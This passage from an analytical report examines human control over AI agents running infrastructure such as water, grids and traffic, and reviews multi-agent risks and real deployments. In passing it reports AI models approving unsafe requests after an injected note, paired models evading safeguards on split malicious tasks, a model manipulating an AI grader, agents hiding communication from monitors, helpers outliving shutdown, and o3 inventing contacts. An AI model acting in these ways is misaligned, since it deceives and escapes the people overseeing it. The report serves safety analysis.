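Neither condition requires a person at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can be in control while distant from the event in time or space. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic engineering, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and a machine. Under the tracking condition, control depends on how well the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. A carefully written mandate could therefore keep the dosing agent under meaningful human control at 2:11 even if the operator were asleep.

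The tracing condition can also fail when nobody has misused anything. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect the commanders to take that responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon. In the town, the supplier's engineers might know that the forecast agent performs badly in floods, while the health officer knows she must answer for the notices but believes the agent can handle floods. Everyone has agreed to the arrangement, but no one both understands the system and feels answerable for it.

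Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee a good result, because a system can follow a person's bad reasons. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons should count, so a utility that wants low costs and a resident who wants less chlorine may disagree about whether the same agent meets the tracking condition.

The conditions for meaningful human control don't always give the same answer as Chin and colleagues' definition. If a flood overwhelms a simple pump that its engineers understand perfectly, the pump may still be under meaningful human control, but the town has lost control of its water. Agents that nobody understands could keep the water clean for years, as the town wants, and still fail the tracing condition.

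### How far is an AI agent like a contractor?

A city can question a contractor, sue it and replace it. The comparison with a contractor supports delegating to AI agents only if the city has similar powers over them.

A contractor who has raised the chlorine dose can explain why, and may mention things the city did not think to ask about. An AI agent can also produce an explanation, but the utility has to check it like any other output. Chin and colleagues write that no employer's instructions cover everything. Human workers fill the gaps with tacit knowledge, including unwritten rules such as not embarrassing the company, but AI systems often learn from data that omits much of this knowledge.

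In one respect, an agent is easier to examine than a human contractor, who can't repeat the same night. If the utility has kept the sensor data and the same version of the agent, it can test tracking directly by rerunning the night with one reading changed and seeing whether the dose changes.

Suing works only in part with AI agents, because they have no money or licence to lose. Any claim has to go to a company or public body behind the agent, and it may be unclear which one. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a contractor a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Employers use bonuses and penalties for the same purpose, though people can cheat. Chin and colleagues imagine a driver who earns a delivery bonus by scanning each parcel at the right address and then keeping the parcel. A city can use such incentives with the supplier of its AI agents, but it needs enforceable limits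 on the agents themselves, such as restrictions on which pumps they can operate.

An AI agent with an off switch is easier to dismiss than a contractor because it needs no notice, but finding someone to do its work the next day is hard. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and reduce it when the systems do worse than what they replaced. They write that AIs should be able to be "promoted, demoted, or even fired", with a fallback ready.

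The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff. Klarna could reverse its decision because it could hire people again. A utility that has let its last operators go has the same right to switch off its AI agents, but it may have nobody to take over their work.

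Changing suppliers may not help much either. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. A new supplier's agents may therefore run on the same model as the old supplier's.

Cities can lose control to human contractors too. A city that has dismissed all its engineers may be unable to judge a contractor's work, and a long contract with a high exit fee can bind it for decades. The comparison therefore can't prove that delegation preserves control. It does identify the powers a city has to keep, though signing a contract doesn't by itself secure any of them.

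### When less control is better

The philosopher Sven Nyholm disputes the assumption that having control is always good and losing it always bad. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but controlling others can be wrong, with slavery as the extreme case, so some forms of control over AI may be wrong too. Nyholm is mainly concerned with humanlike robots, and his moral worry applies little to a program that sets a chlorine dose. Vacek, replying to Nyholm, suggests that people should want limited yet considerable control. Chin and colleagues argue that people need control over the things they care about, such as safe water, and may have it without directly controlling the AI.

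People may have a more practical reason to want less control in some places. Chin and colleagues refer to Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another. An operator who had to approve every small change to the dosing pump might react too slowly to protect the water. She could gain control over the water by giving up some control over the pump.

But this reasoning can excuse too much, because people disagree about which decisions are minor. Chin and colleagues point out that hiring a driver is routine for a delivery company but may be a major decision for the driver. A utility may likewise see a boil-water notice as a routine message it can leave to an agent, but to a parent about to mix baby formula at 3:10 a.m., the notice matters more than anything else the agents do that night.

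## What changes when several AI systems act together?

A group of AI agents may have no member that can be held answerable for the whole job, the way a city can hold a contractor answerable for work done by subcontractors. Each agent can follow its own instructions while the group does something nobody asked for, so a utility that inspects its agents one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

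*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents meant to compete may collude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, focuses on who can step in. An organisation that runs all the agents can inspect or stop any of them. If several organisations share rules, each can stop only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no shared rules. The town's five agents all belong to the water utility, but once they exchange requests with agents at a chemical supplier, no single operator can switch off the whole group.

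A group of AI agents can go wrong in four ways that a single agent can't. One error can mislead all of them, a task can grow as they pass it on, they can amplify each other's responses, and they can begin to act together without permission.

### One error that misleads every agent

A common-cause error is one fault, such as a bad sensor, that causes mistakes in several systems at once. The town's checking agent looks for contradictions between the readings, the forecast, the dose and the warning, but all of these depend on the sensor agent. If a dirty probe shows twice the true chlorine level, the forecast will be too optimistic and the dose too low, but both will fit the reading, so the checking agent will find no contradiction.

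A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three agents check every action, any of them can block it, and each misses 5 per cent of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same bad action is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose all three rely on one sensor that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and then misleads all of them. The rest of the time they perform as before, so the chance becomes

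0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

or about 1 in 50. The group now misses about 160 times as many bad actions, and nearly all the misses come from the sensor. More checkers would barely help, since even ten of them would miss about 1 in 50. It would help far more to connect one of the three checkers to a second sensor, even one that fails just as often, as long as the two sensors fail independently. The group would then miss about 1 in 650.

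Agents can also share a fault because they run on the same or similar models. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance only a third of the time.

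Discussion between agents can make this worse. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group the models may move towards the majority view even if it is wrong. Each agent that joins the majority makes it look stronger to the next.

Reid and colleagues describe how this happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Having models from different companies in the group was not enough to prevent the error.

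### Shared evidence in a power grid

In the calculation, the sensor fails at random, but an attacker can make a sensor fail at the worst moment. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured how false data affect an automatic checker that relies on the same information as the agent it checks.

Grid operators sometimes limit how much power solar plants may export, because too much can push the local voltage out of its safe range. Xia simulated a local network with 26 solar systems. Agents or other software asked to raise some of the export limits, and a checker predicted whether the voltage would stay within 5 per cent of its normal value. The simulation included both a "true" grid, which determined what happened, and the operator's picture of that grid, which was based on measurements, forecasts and equipment records. The checker had access only to the operator's picture. Each of the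 1,654 requests would bring the voltage close to the upper voltage limit, and about half would push it over.

With accurate data, the standard checker approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of the safe ones. When an attacker falsified the data from the solar equipment, the checker approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests, and its tests for bad data rarely raised an alarm. Xia then compared several alternatives.

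| Checker | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 3% |
| Standard, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Standard, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar equipment for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Looks for conflicts between independent meters and the shared data | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the result from independent meters and tests a partial step | 3% | 22% |

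Stricter limits worked poorly, because the wider safety margin blocked every safe request and still let through more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Independent meters helped, but how much depended heavily on how the checker used them. A checker that only looked for conflicts missed false data small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. Blending the independent readings with the corrupted data into one estimate let through 31.9 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 8.4 per cent for a direct recalculation, when both methods were calibrated to reject safe requests equally often.

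Full independence was hard to achieve. The best checker in the table still took one input from equipment the attacker controlled, and attacks tailored to this checker got 87 per cent of unsafe requests past it. Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, which cut the figure to 20 per cent.

Accidental errors in the records also led to unsafe approvals. In some cases, the records listed a solar system on the wrong one of the network's three electrical phases. The standard checker approved 42 per cent of the unsafe requests in these cases, and the best checker approved 12 per cent. The best checker used meters separate from the solar equipment, but it relied on the same faulty records to interpret their readings.

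Xia also gave three of Anthropic's Claude models access to the independent meters and let them decide on the requests. They usually consulted the meters without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data led to a violation. But when Xia added a note to the data saying that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests.

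In a further test, two of the models could call the checker as a tool, and one did so in 93 per cent of runs and the other in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, which came almost entirely from the checker's mistakes. When given false data, a simple script that never called the checker broke the voltage limit in all 52 unsafe cases. Making the check compulsory stopped all 52 violations but also blocked every safe request.

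These figures come from hard cases on one simulated network, so they don't predict how often the agents that grid operators now use will fail. They do support the calculation's main point that a second opinion adds little if it rests on the same evidence as the first.

### A task that outgrows its mandate

Agents can pass parts of a task to other agents, and both the instructions and the authority to act can change on the way. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the first problem by having a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. A model could correctly answer about 96 per cent of factual questions from the original articles, but fewer than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The experiment used an older model, GPT-3.5, and asked for changes of style such as a humorous tone, so newer agents that pass on plain instructions may lose much less information. Still,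 small errors in each rewrite can add up to an unreliable final version.

An agent can gain authority it wasn't given, even when its message is passed on accurately. In the town, the notice agent has permission to warn the public, but the forecast agent doesn't. Suppose the forecast agent writes that people in the eastern district should boil their water. The notice agent may take this as an instruction and send a notice, even though the readings don't meet the conditions in the mandate. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The forecast agent has in effect used a power that the utility never gave it, though both agents may have only been trying to follow their instructions.

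An agent's mandate can also change while it is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer can't simply cancel the deal and has to go through a dispute process.

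Sub-delegation can also make an off switch ineffective, because some agents can start helper agents that might keep running after the original agent has stopped. If the dosing agent had started a helper to adjust the pump, the pump might still receive commands after the town's operator switched off the dosing agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent also stop its helpers, and that helpers shut down by themselves after a set time. They also recommend narrowing permissions at each hand-over and checking authority again before every important action.

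Dividing up a task can also make its purpose hard to recognise. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which researchers split malicious programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. People designed that division, but the result still shows why a utility can't conclude that a group of agents is safe just because each one passed a safety test.

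### Feedback between systems that each behave correctly

In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back to it as input. Suppose the town's forecast agent learned from old records in which operators raised the chlorine dose whenever they suspected contamination, so it forecasts a higher risk of contamination when the dose goes up. The dosing agent raises the dose when the forecast risk goes up, as its instructions require. One cloudy reading can then raise the dose, which raises the forecast risk, which raises the dose again.

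How far the dose rises depends on how strongly each round drives the next. If every increase triggers another one g times as large, a first increase of d adds up to

d + dg + dg² + … = d ÷ (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With a first increase of 0.1 milligrams per litre and g at 0.5, the total is 0.2 milligrams. With g at 0.8, it is 0.5. If g is 1 or more, the dose keeps climbing until it hits the cap of 2 milligrams. The value of g depends on how both agents respond, so a test of either agent alone won't reveal it.

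Feedback loops can also run through a shared resource. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models managed a common fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. An agent that sees others taking too much may respond by taking more. If several towns' agents draw on one reservoir, they could empty it this way without exchanging any messages.

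A well-known case of interacting automated systems is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Hammond and colleagues recount that US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, and trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before.

US market regulators later reconstructed the sequence. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought some of these contracts and began to resell them to one another. This pushed up the volume, so the selling program sold faster while prices fell. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied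 and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, but by about 3:00 most were trading at normal prices again.

The selling program did what its users had set it to do. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies did not attribute the crash to the high-frequency programs, but found that they made it worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are automatic pauses in trading. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price, replaced these pauses from 2013. A circuit breaker works without anyone having to identify the program at fault, and it acts faster than a person could. Reid and colleagues propose similar safeguards for groups of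 AI agents, along with compulsory delays between a decision and its effect.

A water supply is harder to pause than trading. If the town's circuit breaker stopped the dosing pump, untreated water would keep flowing to the taps. The breaker has to switch to the fallback instead, which doesn't depend on any of the agents.

### Coordination nobody authorised

Systems can act together without being told to and without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the programs could not communicate with each other. A program can learn that rivals match every price cut and that a price rise often lasts, and if several programs learn this, drivers pay more. The software did not use language models, but language-model agents have also settled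 on high prices in simulations.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that AI agents OpenAI meant to keep apart acted together in an incident between May and July 2026. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps, and the incident also affected the AI company Hugging Face.

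Unplanned coordination is a particular problem when safety depends on keeping agents separate. Suppose the town rewards both the dosing agent and the checking agent for nights without a dispute. The dosing agent may start to propose only what the checking agent usually accepts, while the checking agent grows more likely to accept those usual proposals. After a year the operator sees fewer disputes and may conclude that the water has become safer, although only the agents' behavior toward each other has changed. This can happen only if the agents learn from experience or the utility retrains them on past results.

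Monitoring messages would not catch this kind of coordination. Reid and colleagues warn that it can also backfire, because agents trained to avoid whatever the monitors flag may learn to communicate in ways the monitors can't read. They recommend keeping the monitors' findings out of training and also watching the group's overall behavior, such as prices or bids that move together. When no one planned the coordination, it is also harder to decide who should be held responsible.

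Hammond and colleagues go further and suggest that a group might develop goals that none of its members has. For example, agents that rely on each other to finish their tasks might begin to protect one another from being switched off. They call this somewhat speculative. The evidence from the petrol stations is much stronger, and it shows that coordination can harm people without any hidden goal.

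### When a group is safer than one agent

Human organisations divide important tasks. A company may require one employee to request a payment and another to approve it, so that neither can steal money alone. Reid and colleagues recommend the same separation of duties for AI agents. A single agent that reads the sensors, sets the dose and warns the public can do all the damage by itself if it fails or an attacker takes control of it. If five agents each have only the permissions they need, a fault in one can do less damage. Hammond and colleagues add that a group can keep working when one member fails, and accept that people could build groups that are more robust than a single agent.

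The results support both this view and the worry about shared faults. Three independent checkers cut the share of missed bad actions from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000. Xia's best checker reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 95 to about 3 per cent because it had evidence outside the attacker's control. Tailored attacks removed nearly all of that advantage. After Xia replaced the input that the attacker could still falsify, the checker still approved 20 per cent of the unsafe requests.

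A critic agent is less useful when it has no new evidence. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the early errors. A checker should therefore compare the final result with what people originally asked for, as well as check that each agent completed its part.

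The agent under review must also have no influence over its checker. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that mentioned ways to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the score in 4 per cent of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, but never when told that people would. An agent trained on text about such methods may therefore use them on an AI checker without being instructed to.

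Using different models can reduce shared blind spots, but it can also create new misunderstandings. Hammond and colleagues simulated two AI drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When both used the same general model, they failed in 2 of 40 trials. When one had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India, they failed in 31 of 40. Agents need common coordination rules even if they use different models and evidence. Reid and colleagues also suggest that each agent answer before seeing the others' answers, which preserves some independence even among similar models.

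The town's best first improvement would be to give the checking agent the power to hold back a dose and a separate chlorine meter in the eastern district that no other agent reads. The utility would then have to test all five agents together, on simulated nights with a broken probe or a delayed message, because testing them one at a time would miss most of the failures above. If it can't afford the meter or the tests, one agent with a pump that physically can't exceed the safe dose may be better than five agents that all rely on the same probe.

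## How far has infrastructure moved from AI advice to AI action?

The town with five water agents is hypothetical, but for decades real infrastructure has acted without human approval. Electricity grids have cut power to whole districts automatically since long before AI agents existed.

### Automatic load shedding

The frequency of a grid's alternating current, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, holds steady only while power stations produce as much electricity as customers use. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can go dark. Utilities therefore install relays in substations to measure the frequency and cut off a block of customers when it falls below a set value. If it keeps falling, more relays cut off more blocks. A relay acts within a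 fraction of a second, leaving no time to ask an operator.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost power from a large wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators shortly after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnected about a million customers. According to Ofgem, the energy regulator, those customers had power again within an hour.

The relays act without supervision, yet nobody treats them as out of control. People choose what frequency triggers them and which districts lose power first. Each relay measures one thing and responds in one way, and engineers can test it with an artificial signal. Engineers know in advance which streets will lose power at 48.8 hertz, and people decide when to reconnect them.

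A fixed rule can still be a bad one. In 2019 the relays also disconnected Newcastle Airport, a mistake that people could correct by changing the list. The problem was worse on commuter trains around London. Their software also followed a fixed rule, shutting the trains down when the frequency fell, but the rail company had not expected this and could not quickly undo it. Some drivers couldn't restart their trains without a technician.

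### From advice to control in Google's data centres

The best-documented step from AI advice to AI action on physical equipment took place in Google's data centres, whose servers need constant cooling. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, power use and pump speeds. Some networks predicted how new settings would affect energy use, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits. The system was still advisory, and people carried out its recommendations. In 2016, DeepMind reported that these had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent.

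In 2018, Google and DeepMind let the AI set the cooling directly in several data centres, partly because operators had found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts the effects of many combinations of settings, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

The AI system discards actions whose results it can't predict with enough confidence. It checks the action it chooses against safety limits the operators set, and the local control system then checks that action against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time and return the cooling to control by conventional rules.

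Savings began at about 12 per cent and reached about 30 per cent after nine months. That is less than the 40 per cent from 2016, though the two figures come from different trials. DeepMind also said it had restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

DeepMind described the system as remaining under the operators' supervision. The operators do oversee the system as a whole, but nobody reviews each change before it takes effect, so under the definitions of the four modes it counts as unsupervised action, although the operators can switch it off. Google could take this step more easily than a water utility because it owned the building, the servers and the AI, and would have borne much of the damage from a mistake.

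DeepMind and Google later tried the approach in other people's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at two sites, conducted with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The AI cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

### Sewers, traffic lights and driverless cars

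South Bend, Indiana, has sewers that carry both sewage and rainwater, like the network in eastern China that Tian and colleagues simulated. For more than a decade, small computer programs have controlled nine valves there, while more than 120 sensors monitor the network. The programs trade spare pipe capacity among themselves, as in a commodities market, and the trades determine how the valves move. Xylem, the company behind the technology, reports that the city cut its sewer overflows by about 70 per cent.

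Traffic lights in Pittsburgh work in a similar way. In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) gave each of nine junctions its own scheduling program. Each program detects approaching vehicles, calculates its junction's green times and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. In the trial, journey times fell by about 25 per cent and waiting times by about 40 per cent. Nobody approves each green light, but the ordinary signal equipment still prevents conflicting ones. Google's Green Light project, by contrast, sends suggested timings to city engineers, who decide whether to use them. Cities can therefore use AI either to recommend timings for traffic signals or to control the signals directly.

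Driverless taxis from the US company Waymo normally drive with nobody approving their manoeuvres, but they can ask remote staff to confirm their reading of an unclear situation. On 20 December 2025, a blackout put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But many cars still asked for confirmation. Each request was sensible, but so many came at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

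### Language-model agents on simulated grids

Researchers have gone further than utilities in letting AI act on the power grid, at least in simulation. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built a group of five agents to repair a network when the voltage somewhere is outside its permitted range, a line carries too much power, or part of the network is disconnected.

The topology agent reads the layout of the network and lists the problems. The planner, which runs on a language model, writes a plan that may open or close switches, add batteries and set their output, or reduce customers' consumption. Its instructions tell it to prefer these actions in that order. The executor turns the plan into commands for a power-flow solver, a standard program that calculates voltages and currents, and applies them to a copy of the network. The validator then runs the analysis again. It approves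 the plan if the problems are solved and no new ones have appeared. If the network has not improved, the validator restores the copy to its earlier state and the planner tries again. The summariser then writes an explanation for people and stores the case as possible training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the group on two standard distribution networks, with 14 and 69 connection points, and a standard transmission network with 30. The hardest case had 29 problems at once, and in another a fault cut off 13 points from the supply. Four of the six language models they tried as planner solved every case, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 per cent of them. The weakest hardly ever reduced customers' consumption, which may explain its failures in cases where nothing else would work. All six models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

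The fastest model took just under six seconds on average, and two larger ones took more than 16. That may be fast enough for an overloaded line, which can often carry the excess for some minutes, but it is far too slow to replace load shedding. One of the permitted actions, adding a battery at a chosen point, is a planning decision rather than a control-room one, because installing a battery takes much longer than a control-room response allows.

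The perfect scores are little evidence that the agents beat existing methods, because Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with one another and left a comparison with conventional optimisation software for later. They present the system as an exploration, not as ready for production, and have not yet tested it on networks with thousands of connection points. The validator checks each plan on a copy of the network, so any error in the copy carries over to its result. Xia measured the same weakness in grid checkers.

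Grid-Agent, as tested, changes only a simulation, so it makes no intervention. If a utility connected it to real switches and an operator confirmed its actions after the validator approved them, it would be in approval mode. Without the operator's confirmation, this would be unsupervised action, because the validator is another agent and not a person.

A harder test gave more modest results. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, built an agent to repair simulated networks after a component failed. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3 per cent. They recommend that a language model plan the work but call trusted software for every physical quantity, never calculating one itself. A separate check should stop any result that breaks a physical or operating limit before it reaches the operator. In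 another of their tests, on charging schedules for electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as an agent that called an optimiser.

Rojas and colleagues write that such agent skills "have barely reached" engineering work that needs verified calculations. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often test agents on benchmarks that leave out what real operations demand, and that human oversight of the agents is inadequate in all four fields they covered: power systems, vehicles and robots, large computing centres, and communication networks.

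### What utilities use AI for in 2026

The known uses of AI at utilities are mostly prediction and inspection. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection from a trade publication, lists forecasting weather and electricity demand, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers use less power when supply is tight. New York utilities use AI to predict outages, and the state's power authority uses it to find overgrown vegetation in drone images. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping, and finding faulty equipment early. In most of these uses, a person still has to act on the output by sending a crew or changing a plan.

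Demand response is harder to classify as advice or action. A forecast is advice if staff use it to decide when to telephone large customers, but an intervention if it automatically turns down thousands of air conditioners. A general list of AI uses doesn't show which of the two a utility has.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported that New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as AI systems do more to manage utilities. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and what it calls "functional brittleness".

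The order defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. This broad definition makes it hard for a utility to leave a system out, but it also puts programs that predict outages on the same list as programs that open breakers. The commission will learn how far utilities have moved towards action only if the utilities describe what happens after each output.

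Connecticut may follow. In October 2026, its attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI (Roman, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

The US Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets out the grid aims of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up research with AI. The programme seeks to make decisions 20 to 100 times as fast in planning, new connections, operations and security, and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 per cent. For a study that takes a year, this would save months and leave plenty of time for review. But a control-room decision that now takes ten minutes would take 6 to 30 seconds, and an operator could do little more than accept it.

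So far the programme is paying for research. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists nearly 300 projects, which won their funding only in July 2026. Their teams will help "develop and demonstrate" ways of working with AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 of the projects, some on planning and operating the grid (PNNL, 2026), and the National Laboratory of the Rockies has 12 awards, including one on Alaskan utilities (NLR, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes tools that would manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Supporting operators is advisory use, but managing operations could mean any of the four modes.

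### Who may give an order in the control room

On the North American high-voltage grid, the authority to act belongs to organisations and the people they employ. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, which are mandatory in the United States once federal regulators approve them. The standards define an operating instruction as a command from the personnel responsible for running the grid in real time. Companies must staff key control-room positions with NERC-certified operators. Power stations and local utilities must follow the instructions they receive unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

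Texas operators used this authority in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down many power stations. The grid's frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which the automatic relays would have started to disconnect customers. The operators had already begun ordering utilities to cut off customers, and those orders kept the grid running.

An AI agent can't hold a certificate, so under these rules its recommendation becomes an operating instruction only when an authorised person issues it. This gives language models an advisory role by default. But the same standards also cover automatic load shedding, so a utility can let a device act alone if it has designed the scheme beforehand and is accountable for it. The NERC standards don't cover most local distribution lines or waterworks. A utility that wanted to try unsupervised agents would therefore face fewer of these obstacles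 on a neighbourhood network, the kind on which Xia and Zhang and colleagues ran many of their simulations.

### Several agents and nobody in between

The cases differ in how far they have left the laboratory and in what a person can still stop.

| System | Status | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | In use | Unsupervised action by a fixed rule, without AI |
| Google's cooling, 2016 | In use | Advisory |
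| Google's cooling, from 2018 | In use | Unsupervised action with an off switch |
| South Bend's sewer valves | In use | Unsupervised action by several programs |
| Pittsburgh's traffic lights | In use | Unsupervised action by several programs |
| Waymo's taxis | In use | Unsupervised action, with approval in some unclear situations |
| Known AI uses at New York utilities | In use | Mostly advisory |
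| Grid-Agent | Simulation | No intervention yet |
| Genesis Mission tools for operators | Research | Advisory if they only support operators |

Several AI agents already act unsupervised on critical infrastructure, if "agent" is used in its older sense. The programs in South Bend and Pittsburgh share information, divide the work and move real equipment without waiting for approval. Their choices are narrow, though. The program at a Pittsburgh junction can give more green time to one street or another, but it can't close the road or write to the residents.

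As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a group of language-model agents acting on a live power grid, waterworks or transport network. Tian and colleagues and Wen and colleagues ran their water agents only on simulated networks. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* comes closest to describing live use. It lists "multi-agent decision-making support tools" among infrastructure operators' recent uses of AI, but judging by their name, these tools are advisory.

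The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns of the rapid spread of AI systems that "execute tasks without human oversight" or provide the main basis for federal decisions. The warning covers government, defence and infrastructure together, so it doesn't establish that such systems operate pumps or breakers. The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that they don't, because private companies own most US infrastructure, and New York's regulators had to order utilities to tell them where they use AI.

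### Dependence without a dramatic step

A utility can come to depend on AI without giving it direct control of equipment. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core work. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, "leaving fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course".

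They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They want safeguards now, because changes will be harder and more expensive once AI is part of daily operations. AI also depends on infrastructure for electricity, water and telecommunications. If a utility uses an AI system in a distant data centre to restore power, the blackout may cut its connection to that system, so it needs a fallback that works without it.

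The known uses of AI in New York don't yet support the prediction that people will lose opportunities to intervene. A utility that lost its drone analysis for a week would send people to look at the trees. Losing its demand forecast would cause more trouble, but a utility that still had experienced staff could make a rougher forecast.

Operators' practice matters most in unusual conditions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems built for statistically familiar kinds of uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next, and recommends limits on how much such systems may do alone. An AI forecast that works on 360 ordinary days a year may fail during an ice storm, leaving operators who have relied on it all year to run the grid on their own judgement.

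## How far has public health moved from AI advice to AI action?

Public health works mostly through people, who can refuse, misunderstand or stop listening. Unlike a valve, which opens when the command reaches it, a resident may ignore a boil-water notice. So far, AI systems in this field have mainly chosen whom to test, call or treat, and people have carried out those decisions.

### Acting on people instead of pumps

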